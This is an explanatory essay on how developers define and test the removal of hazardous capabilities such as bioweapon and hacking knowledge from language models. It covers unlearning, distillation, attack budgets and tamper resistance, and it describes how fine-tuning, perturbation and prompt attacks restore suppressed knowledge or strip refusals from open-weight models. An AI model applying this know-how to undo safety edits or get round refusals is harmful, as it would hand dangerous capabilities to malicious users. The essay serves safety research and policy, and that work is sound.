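Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave the student random initial weights. They reasoned that it would learn an edited teacher's behavior but not any capability that remained hidden in the teacher's weights.

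The first experiment tested whether matching the outputs of a model that never had the capability is enough to remove it. It used a small language model trained on English and Korean, and a reference model trained on English alone. The bilingual model was then trained to copy the reference model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When both were fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The results were similar for models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. These experiments support the argument that indistinguishable outputs are not enough to show that a capability has been removed.

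A developer who wants to remove a capability usually has no reference model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean or multiplication with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained student models to imitate the suppressed model. The students relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Their resistance to relearning depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic test, RMU reduced accuracy on the retained operations to 62% and left some of the skill it was meant to remove, and its student was less resistant to relearning than the others.

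The first edit needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. But training the student took as many steps as training the original model. To reduce this cost, the researchers damaged the suppressed model instead of discarding it, and used distillation to repair it. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

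where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ determines how much of the suppressed model to destroy. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ none of the old weights survive. The researchers call this method UNDO.

More damage made relearning slower but made repair take more compute. For Korean, resistance to relearning grew roughly in proportion to the compute used, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the benefit became meaningful only at about $\alpha = 0.55$. At $\alpha = 0.6$, repair used around 35% of the original training data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, so the ratio was about 1. It used 60–80% of the compute that retraining needed, a modest saving.

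Results for hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and tested it on the biology and hacking questions in WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning in every case, but at $\alpha = 0.25$ it also lowered the MMLU score by about five percentage points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. At $\alpha = 0.6$, MMLU accuracy was still 25% after the repair, no better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to too little training, since they repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train it. The smaller experiments make that explanation plausible, but only a developer with far more compute could confirm it.

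### What a ratio of 1 leaves open

The ratio depends on which attack the tester uses. If the best attack restores the biology model in 200 steps and a weaker one takes 5,000, a tester who knows only the weaker one will report 0.5 instead of 0.02. Deeb and Roger ran into this problem with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. When they searched more widely for good training settings, they recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the unedited model. Lee and colleagues found that RepNoise withstood some attacks better than others and was especially weak against one that slightly disturbed the weights before fine-tuning.

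The amount of data available to the adversary matters too. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never learned to respond to check needed 5–20 times as many tokens as models that had learned the skill and lost it, a ratio of 0.05 to 0.2. When the researchers supplied only a tenth of the relevant examples, the never-taught models reached the target in 5 of 13 cases. The others reached it in 51 of 52, half of those times before seeing any of the returned examples. An adversary with little hazardous data would therefore gain even more from a badly edited model than the original ratio suggests.

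The sensible response is to use the known attack that needs the least training, as Lee and colleagues did by trying ten learning rates and reporting the most successful at each stage. This makes the ratio more accurate but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. An undiscovered, more efficient attack on the edited model would make the true ratio lower than the measured one, and an undiscovered, more efficient way of teaching the comparison model would make it higher. A high ratio also doesn't prove that the information is gone. If a developer found a way to hide knowledge in the weights so that fine-tuning could not reach it, the ratio could be 1 or more even though the model still contained all of that knowledge. For safety that might be good enough, as Deeb and Roger accept in principle, until somebody found a way to recover the knowledge.

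A different objection is that a ratio of 1 does not make a model safe if learning the capability afresh takes little training. Marosi and Antal trained language models with 7 billion weights without teaching them the capitals of countries, then introduced the capitals at different points in training. The more the models had learned about everything else, the less data they needed to learn the capitals. At the last three points, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% as much data as an untrained model, and another needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%.

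Suppose that learning hazardous biology afresh takes 10,000 steps for this year's model and 1,000 for next year's. If both developers achieve a ratio of 1, both have removed the capability completely by this definition, but restoring it takes a tenth as many steps in the newer model.

A defender of the definition can reply that the ratio measures how well the edit worked, not how dangerous the model is. At a ratio of 1, an adversary has no reason to prefer the edited weights to a similar model that never learned the subject. If such models are freely available, making the edited one even harder to retrain would achieve little. Even when an edit falls short of a ratio of 1, Shah and colleagues expect the added difficulty of restoring the capability to reduce risk, particularly for closed models, whose developers have other defences.

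The reply is sound, but it means a developer can't use the ratio alone to judge whether an open-weight model is safe to release. The developer also has to report the denominator, in steps, data or money, and compare it with the resources a dangerous adversary could have.

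## Removal as staying below a danger threshold under a stated attack budget

Another definition requires the developer to state an attack budget, which limits the resources and methods the adversary may use, and a danger threshold, the performance level above which the capability counts as hazardous. Removal succeeds if no attack within the budget raises performance above the threshold and the model's useful skills remain largely intact.

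Testers rate burglary-resistant safes in a similar way. One common rating means that a skilled team with power tools failed to open the safe in 30 minutes of work. A team with more time might still open it, so a buyer who expects burglars to have a whole weekend needs a stronger safe. Under this definition, the edited biology model can differ from a retrained one and still contain traces of the hazardous papers, as long as nobody within the budget can make dangerous use of them.

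### The worst-case formula

Proud and Fram write the definition as two conditions:

$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta; \theta_0) \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a \in A(B),\, f \in F} M_f(\text{cast}(a(\theta))) \le \tau$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones. The condition on the left caps $\Delta U_{\text{retain}}$, the loss of performance on skills the model should keep, at $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ of the indistinguishability definitions). When Proud and Fram tried to remove Perl, they allowed pass rates in Python and Bash to fall by less than 10 percentage points each. They allowed error on general text to rise by less than 0.05 nats, so the probability the model gave to the correct next token could fall by about 5% on average.

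The condition on the right concerns the model after an attack. $B$ is the budget, $A(B)$ is the set of all attacks that fit within it, and $a(\theta)$ is the weights that an attack $a$ produces. Making no attack fits within any budget, so the unattacked model has to pass as well. $M_f$ is the score on the hazardous capability when testers ask their questions in format $f$, and $F$ is the set of formats they consider. Formats matter because an edit can stop a model from answering in one format but not in another, as in the model that refused geography questions but could still recognise the right answers. $\tau$ is the danger threshold.

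The remaining term, $\text{cast}$, is rounding. Training programs usually store each weight with more digits than the published file does. In bf16, a common format for published weights, the values on either side of 0.0123 are about 0.00006 away, so an edit that moves such a weight by less than 0.00003 disappears when the developer saves the file. A developer who tests only the unrounded copy is therefore testing a different model from the one people download. Rounding can also erase a very gentle attack, but it is no defence, because Proud and Fram found that it barely weakened stronger ones. An adversary who holds the weights can also run the attacked model without rounding. For an open-weight model, testers should therefore use whichever precision gives the highest score.

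### Passing on average and failing at the maximum

Suppose the developer of the biology model sets the threshold at 50, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect score. Testers try the model unattacked and after two attacks, in three question formats, with these invented results:

| | Written answers | Multiple choice | Judging suggested answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 27 | 31 |
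| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | 12 | 30 | 44 |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | 30 | 38 | 71 |

The nine scores average 32, well below the threshold, so the model passes if the developer uses the average. It also passes if the developer takes the strongest attack but averages over the formats, which gives 46, or if the testers use only multiple-choice questions, where the highest score is 38. It fails under the formula because one combination of attack and format reaches 71. An adversary can try several combinations and keep the one that works, so low scores on the others don't make the model safe.

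Taking the maximum tends to select lucky scores. If the true score were 45 in all nine cells and each measurement had a typical error of 5 points, the highest measured score would average about 52, and a model that should pass would usually fail. Testers can correct for this by retesting the worst combination with new questions.

Correcting for untried attacks is harder. Strictly speaking, each simulated attack gives a lower bound on what an adversary could extract, because an untried attack within the same budget might do better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) instead describes simulated attacks as giving "tighter upper bounds".

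### Training a model against a budget

An attack budget can guide how a safeguard is trained as well as how it is tested. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (ICLR 2025), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues considered an adversary with full access to the weights but a limited compute budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps. They assumed that the adversary would not spend a significant fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

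Their method, TAR, starts with an ordinary safeguard and then rehearses attacks on it. In each round, the program picks simulated attacks at random, applies them to copies of the model, and measures how far each copy is from being safe. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would achieve less. The aim is to find the weights that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_{\text{train}}}\!\left[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

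$L_{\text{TR}}$ measures how unsafe the model is after an attack, $L_{\text{retain}}$ measures the damage to other skills, and the two $\lambda$s set their relative importance. $A_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and the kinds and lengths of attack in it reflect the developer's assumptions about the budget. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over those attacks, whereas Proud and Fram's formula takes a maximum.

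The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ strongly affected how long the model resisted the simulated attack. An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible. The model learned to produce a very large error during the first few steps, after which the error fell quickly and stayed low. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next token, and the resistance lasted through all 64 steps. A developer who checked only the first few steps could have mistaken the earlier approach for a success.

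"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested its method, TAR, on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using 26 fine-tuning attacks. On WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and an average of 35.2% after them, while a model edited with RMU went from 31.2% to 64.9%. TAR resisted the attacks much better than RMU, but the average can't show that the model meets a worst-case definition. If four of the 26 attacks had restored the full 70.5% and the other 22 had had no effect, the average would have been 34.6%.

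TAR also reduced accuracy on the other subjects in the MMLU exam, by 12.6 percentage points for the biology version, 11.7 for chemistry and 7.5 for cybersecurity. Only the cybersecurity version would meet a damage limit of 10 points.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm and stated both an attack budget and a danger threshold. It assumed that the adversary had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

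The threshold was OpenAI's own "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, compared with what they could do without it. OpenAI tested the model on related skills, such as practical laboratory knowledge and finding mistakes in experimental procedures, rather than giving it to novices and measuring directly how much it helped them.

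Extra training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. After further training in biology, the model scored one point above o3 on the test of practical knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. It did about as well as o3 overall on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

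Training gpt-oss for hacking made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An adversary might be able to make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on someone else's live system would risk detection. An attack budget for hacking therefore needs to limit the number of attempts as well as the amount of training.

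OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. The test was demanding, since few adversaries have training methods as good as OpenAI's. But the comparison with o3 shows only that the attacked model was about as capable in biology as one that OpenAI had placed below High, not how far below the threshold it was. The researchers note that more elaborate tools, or further pretraining on the hazardous documents they had filtered out, might have raised the scores.

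OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that were already available. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, but on most tests another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. OpenAI judged the added risk to be small, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

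### Testing before release in 2026

The framework by Tse and colleagues at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI treats worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release. It also describes Z.AI's staged release of its model GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

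A staged release gives the developer time to find a problem while it can still withhold the weights. The staged release can show that a model meets the worst-case definition only if evaluators also attack the weights.

Developers also have to decide when an earlier test is good enough for a new model. OpenAI applied its worst-case estimate for gpt-oss to gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of fine-tuned versions that classify content. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that OpenAI did this because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data when it trained them. This is plausible, since an adversary could start from the original gpt-oss anyway. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release.

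### Who sets the threshold

OpenAI wrote its own threshold, ran the test and had an internal group review the result. Other developers can do the same with different thresholds, and a developer who wants to publish a model has an incentive to set $\tau$ high and $B$ low. Tse and colleagues observe that no one has yet developed risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

Setting a threshold requires deciding how much risk is acceptable and what test score corresponds to that risk. The first decision is political because most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers, and the second takes technical expertise. A public authority could sensibly set the acceptable risk, and evaluators independent of the developer could translate it into a score. The translation is likely to be rough, because nobody knows how many more people could make a weapon if a model scored 60% instead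 of 50% on a biology exam.

Tse and colleagues want the threshold to depend on both the model and the society that receives it. They weigh how well society could withstand the harm against what the model can do, how people will deploy it and who might misuse it. Mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, would make the same biological knowledge less dangerous. But open-weight models and epidemics both cross borders, so good checks in the developer's country may not justify a higher threshold.

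They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability at release than a closed one, because an adversary can add to that capability by fine-tuning. The worst-case formula already accounts for this because it uses the model's score after the attack. A lower $\tau$ would still make sense as a margin for attacks the testers missed, since the developer can't withdraw the weights later.

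### Which budget is realistic

Tse and colleagues' *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) approaches this question by sorting likely attackers into four levels before release. Ordinary users rely on other people's tools and don't change the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors have data, money and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

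Developers should include fine-tuning in the test even though most people who download a model are ordinary users, because only one capable team has to carry out the attack. If that team publishes the modified model, everyone else can get a model without safeguards for almost nothing. Such models are already circulating. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on open-weight models that people had modified to stop them refusing. The budget should therefore match the most capable group that might share its work, even if the people the developer fears most have no technical skill.

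A sensible upper limit on the attack budget is the cost of obtaining the capability without the edited weights, for example by teaching it to another open model. Tamirisa et al. and OpenAI both used a version of this limit when they excluded adversaries who could train a model from scratch. Their limit may be too high, since adding one subject to an existing model usually costs far less than training a whole model.

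A budget must also specify more than one resource. "500 steps of fine-tuning" doesn't specify how much text each step uses or whether the text is relevant. An adversary with a million dollars but no hazardous papers may achieve less than one with a thousand dollars and a good collection of them. A usable budget would specify limits on computing, data, skill, time and the number of attempts, and whether the adversary may use other AI models.

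### Absolute ability or gain over the alternatives

A developer can compare the attacked model with a fixed danger threshold or with what adversaries already have. The argument for the second comparison is that a new model makes little difference if an equally dangerous one is free to download. In that case, a strict fixed threshold could keep a useful model from the public without limiting what adversaries can do.

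A limit on marginal risk can fail because each release may raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the danger threshold is 50, the best open model scores 40 after attack, and each developer may exceed the current best by 3 points. Four releases in a row, each within the limit, could take the best score to 43, 46, 49 and then 52, which is above the threshold. OpenAI gives this as a reason to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

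The baseline can move quickly. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, which *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes as built for coding and for working as an agent. The next day, Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. Marshall (2026) points out in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that neither model matches the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working at a command line. That test doesn't measure danger, but if it did, both companies could have argued that their releases added no new danger.

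Even an absolute threshold can contain a comparison. OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with having no such model. If the novice's other resources include last year's open models, the threshold can gradually drift in the same way. To prevent this, the developer has to fix the baseline at a particular date.

Absolute ability is the better measure for a claim of removal. An unedited biology model with all its hazardous knowledge would show no gain over a rival model with the same knowledge, even though nothing had been removed. The gain is useful for deciding whether publishing the model would make the world more dangerous.

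### Why a budget ages

Suppose the cheapest successful attack on the edited biology model costs $3 million, and the developer has promised safety against attacks costing up to $1 million. If the cost of the same attack halves every year, it falls to $1 million in about 19 months. In general, a promise lasts for

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{C}{B}$$

where $C$ is the cost of the cheapest successful attack at release, $B$ is the budget and $h$ is the time in which the cost halves. With $h$ at one year, an attack cost ten times the budget gives 3.3 years of protection, and a hundred times gives 6.6. The developer has to double the cost of attack to gain each extra year. The real halving time is uncertain, and a single new attack could cut the cost overnight.

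An attack takes engineering as well as compute. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open came with ready-made support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Deutscher's *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (2026) reports that Reflection AI published its post-training recipes for Beam along with the weights. The ready-made support and the recipes help researchers and businesses adapt the models, but they also spare an adversary some of the engineering that an attack budget might have counted as an obstacle.

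AI agents reduce the need for skill further. The adversary OpenAI imagined had to understand machine learning and assemble specialist data, and its researchers thought building some of their own data sets took more expertise than a novice would have. An agent that can write training code, search for suitable data, compare settings and repair failed runs lets someone replace much of that expertise with computing time. It can also try many more attacks than a small human team. A budget of "three engineers for a month" would then allow a far stronger attack than when the developer ran the test.

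If the budget is stated in arithmetic operations and training examples instead of dollars and staff, falling prices don't affect it, but better methods still let an attacker do more with the same budget. Meanwhile, better defences outside the model, such as wider screening of DNA orders, may make the same capability less dangerous. A developer who publishes weights has to forecast both trends and set $B$ for adversaries in later years as well as at release.

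## The view that a capability cannot be specified precisely enough to remove

Every definition so far requires specifying what the model should lose. A comparison with retraining needs a forget set, and a danger threshold needs a test that covers the hazardous subject. Several research groups doubt that anyone can describe a hazardous capability well enough for either purpose. If they are right, better unlearning methods won't solve the problem, because nobody can say exactly what the methods should achieve.

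### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, describe five mismatches between what unlearning methods do and what people want from them. One is that suppressing an answer doesn't remove the data behind it, which matters when a law requires that data to be removed.

The reverse mismatch is more serious for hazardous capabilities. A model can still produce outputs similar to data that was left out of its training. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. Its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include personal photographs taken at places like Disney World. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model produced an image that a court might well consider a copy.

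A developer who expects this can delete more, but the list can then be too broad. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might remove Spider-Man, along with much that nobody wanted to lose. Bogen and colleagues give a safety example from chemistry. A high-school course contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but few people would want to remove all high-school chemistry from a model.

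They also distinguish a model from its outputs, which depend on the prompt as well as the weights. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's medical records, but the model has learned from the records of similar people. A user who types in that person's age and address may still get a correct guess about their health.

The outputs, in turn, differ from the uses people make of them. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may need help with a single reaction that they don't understand. The same explanation would be harmless in a student's hands, and no edit to the weights can withhold it from only one of them. The danger can still be defined. Bogen and colleagues note that companies often define such risks by how much a model helps a particular kind of user, as OpenAI's High level does. Evaluators can test for that, even though no such test will catch every misuse.

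Unlearning can also damage knowledge it was not meant to remove, as TAR did when it lowered accuracy on unrelated exam subjects.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not expect a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this expectation to what the computer scientist Ed Felten called the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer, the hope that a personal computer could run every program except the harmful ones. Nobody knows how to build such a computer. A device as limited as a toaster can't design a weapon, but it also can't do much else.

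### Subjects without clear edges

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to a change in what unlearning is meant to remove. Researchers used to target a data point, such as one labelled photograph, and found exact ways to remove its influence. Now the target is often a concept, such as all dangerous knowledge about bioweapons, which no list of data points defines. The training data add to the difficulty because they contain many near-copies and summaries. A model can learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopaedia articles, without being trained on the books.

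Rando and colleagues argue that a list of forbidden outputs would miss some harmful uses of a model, because people can express the same knowledge in many ways. A user can also split a harmful question into several harmless ones, and none of the answers would be on the list. These problems remain even though a model should never give certain answers in any context, which might seem to make the task easier than older security problems. Judging the answers is also hard, because people who aren't experts have trouble telling whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

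Rando and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on fooling image classifiers, where researchers agreed on an artificial rule, such as letting an attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Real attackers had no reason to obey the rule, but it gave researchers a shared problem and a clear way to measure whether a defence worked. Even that problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Rando and colleagues therefore recommend narrow, formal problems when the aim is scientific understanding.

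The argument that a capability cannot be specified precisely enough to remove is stronger against vague claims of removal than against removal itself. Keeping a model's test score below a danger threshold under a stated attack budget is a well-defined problem, although the score is only a proxy for the real danger.

### Putting the knowledge back in the prompt

A good list of documents would still leave the problem that Shumailov and colleagues illustrated with tigers, in which an adversary restores a deleted concept by defining it in the prompt. They write it as

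$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ is the model after unlearning, and $\hat{X}$ stands for questions on the forbidden subject. With the right prompt, the edited model answers about as well as the original did. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, and they include knowledge that the model never learned in the first place.

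The retrained reference has the same weakness, so a model that meets the formal definition could still reason about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues think the field needs a way to limit a model's reasoning regardless of what the prompt contains, but they don't know of one.

Proponents of this view expect the input and output filters they recommend to be imperfect too, because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context. Training the model to treat a subject as off limits requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses, and a refusal may show a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing.

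Rando and colleagues mention a trivial case in which a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness. Shumailov and colleagues ask who should be held responsible when a user adds one innocent fact and the model infers the rest, but they leave the question open.

A definition with an attack budget can account for knowledge supplied in the prompt better than one based on comparison with a retrained model. The budget can specify which documents the adversary may supply, and testers can measure the model's score with those documents in the prompt. Bogen and colleagues point out that the usual tests don't do this. A multiple-choice exam such as WMDP doesn't allow the open-ended reasoning that supplied material makes possible.

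### Reserving the word for defined data sets

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to end the confusion by reserving "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, so that the result is almost indistinguishable from a model retrained without that set. The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ bound is one way to define "almost". They regard most other attempts to make a model forget as policy-defined behaviour control, and would use other names for them, such as suppression, editing or refusal.

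Their reason is that these other goals depend on choices that the training data does not settle. A developer who wants a model to forget how to make bombs must decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also much of the relevant chemistry. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody must decide whether it may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital.

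Under this proposal, a low WMDP score is evidence of capability suppression, not unlearning, because it doesn't show that the model resembles a retrained one. Most of what the developer of the biology model wants would also have to be called something other than unlearning.

The proposal makes unlearning stricter in one respect. Suppose a company trains its model on mathematical reasoning copied from a competitor's model without permission, and then has to make its model unlearn it. If a model retrained without the copied material would be worse at mathematics in general, the unlearned model must be worse too, so refusing to answer the copied problems would not be enough. Yoon and colleagues call such transferable skills derived capabilities and want researchers to test for them with new problems outside the forget set.

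For hazardous subjects, the same rule can work against safety, because under it the unlearned model should keep any dangerous answer that the retrained reference can give. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and describe a developer who still wants the model to withhold such answers as pursuing a policy.

Stricter terms would stop developers from presenting a low test score as proof that a model has forgotten something. But the developer of the biology model still couldn't use them to determine when a policy-defined removal has succeeded. Yoon and colleagues want researchers to judge such work by its own stated criteria, but someone still has to write those criteria. They would also accept labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each comes with a definite guarantee and a model to compare against.

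### Untraining a set and unlearning a behaviour

Triantafillou and colleagues propose a comparison model for behaviours. Triantafillou, who co-wrote both *UnUnlearning* and the paper on the five mismatches, does not treat unlearning as a cure-all. Her team uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour. The names are based on the difference between training, which reduces a model's errors on the examples it is given, and learning, which carries over to new ones.

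In the notation used earlier, with $F$ for the forget set and $F_{\text{full}}$ for every example of the behaviour in the training data $D$, the two goals are

$$\text{untraining:}\quad U(A(D), D, F) \approx A(D \setminus F)$$

$$\text{unlearning:}\quad U(A(D), D, F) \approx A(D \setminus F_{\text{full}})$$

Here $\approx$ means that the procedures on the two sides produce models with nearly the same probabilities. Untraining and unlearning both receive the same forget set. Untraining has to match a model trained without those examples, while unlearning has to match a model trained without any example of the behaviour, including those the developer failed to put in the forget set. If the forget set contains every example of the behaviour, the two goals are identical.

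Suppose the biology model's training data included 1,000 hazardous papers and the developer has found 100 of them. Most of the 100 describe methods that also appear in the other 900, but one reports a measurement found nowhere else. Perfect untraining would remove the measurement and leave the methods. Perfect unlearning would remove both, except for anything the model could work out from ordinary biology.

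The two goals differ most when a model has generalised without memorising. Triantafillou and colleagues measure memorisation by how much training on an example $x$ improves the model's answer to that same example:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained with } x] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained without } x]$$

If a model answers 90% of the questions about a hazardous paper correctly when trained on it and 89% when not, the paper's score is 0.01. All 100 listed papers could score this low if the model has learned the general methods from the whole collection. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that untraining such a forget set should leave the model unchanged. Unlearning, by contrast, would require a large change, because a model trained on none of the 1,000 papers might answer only 30% of the questions correctly.

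For a larger forget set, leaving the weights unchanged is correct only if removing the whole set has little effect. In a set of 100 papers, each paper's score can be low because the other 99 make up for its absence, so removing all 100 together might have a large effect.

The distinction also affects which tests make sense. Membership inference, in which a tester tries to guess whether a document was in the training data, suits untraining. For a hazardous capability it can mislead, because a model might show no trace of the 100 listed papers and still retain everything in the other 900. Methods that do well at one task can fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for a complete list of the bad examples failed badly when given only part of the list.

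This answers part of the sceptics' case. CommonCanvas is an example of what untraining leaves behind. The holiday photographs show Mickey Mouse, so they belong in $F_{\text{full}}$, and a model trained without them would probably draw him much worse. A concept can also have a definite reference model even if nobody has listed all its examples.

The choice of $F_{\text{full}}$ is still a matter of policy. Someone has to decide whether a paper on how viruses enter cells is an example of the hazardous capability, and different answers lead to different reference models. A small forget set doesn't settle the question, because one hundred papers on toxins could be a sample of weapons research, of toxicology or of biochemistry. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open how large a sample a method would need. Yoon and colleagues' objection therefore still applies in a narrower form. The documents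 that belong in $F_{\text{full}}$ cannot be determined from the data alone, although the target is as definite as in a privacy case once a policy has classified them.

The definition also does not address dangerous conclusions that a model can derive from harmless textbooks, because the textbooks stay in the reference model's training data.

### Capabilities with no natural set of examples

Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours for which leaving out a well-defined part of the training data gives a meaningful comparison. Their counterexample is edge detection, a vision model's ability to find the outlines of objects. Almost any photograph helps a model learn it, so $F_{\text{full}}$ would have to include nearly the whole data set, and the reference model would have learned almost nothing. They suggest that such capabilities may need a different definition.

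Some of what makes a biology model dangerous probably falls on each side of this limit. Facts about a particular pathogen come from a limited number of papers. Despite their doubts, Bogen and colleagues accept that a developer may be able to leave out data with a high potential for harm, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But the ability to plan an experiment, or to work out why one failed, comes from training on all kinds of science. A novice trying to build a weapon might need that help as much as any secret fact, which is why OpenAI tested gpt-oss on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

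### What Moonshot's cuts achieved

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a rare measurement of what happens when a developer leaves the obvious examples of a dual-use skill out of the training data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

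Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test. The model receives a program's source code and a hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, and has three attempts to exploit the flaw. Constantin gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
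| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Leaving out the data reduced the model's gain over its predecessor by about a sixth (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). The loss of skill may be somewhat larger than this suggests, because differences in scores tend to shrink near the top of a scale. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved about four out of five.

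For these training stages, the released model is the retrained reference, because Moonshot trained it without the security data rather than editing the data's influence out of finished weights. A perfect untraining method applied to the version that scored 90.5% would therefore have produced a model that scored around 81%. If Moonshot's filter caught every example of security work, a perfect unlearning method would not have lowered the score any further.

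There are at least three possible reasons why so much ability remained. The filter may have missed some of the relevant material. The model may have kept security knowledge from Kimi K3, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of that model, and the extra training may have made that knowledge more usable. Or general coding practice may teach most of what hacking requires. Maier favours the last explanation, which is plausible because repairing a flaw takes much the same understanding of code as exploiting it. The scores alone can't distinguish between the three. A developer could learn more by filtering the pretraining data as well and repeating the comparison.

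ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had a more modest goal than removal, which was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cuts made a difference by that standard, since the version with the security data would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test and the released version scored below it. Neither the goal nor the result supports a claim that the model has lost the ability to hack.

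### Drawing a line through a dual-use skill

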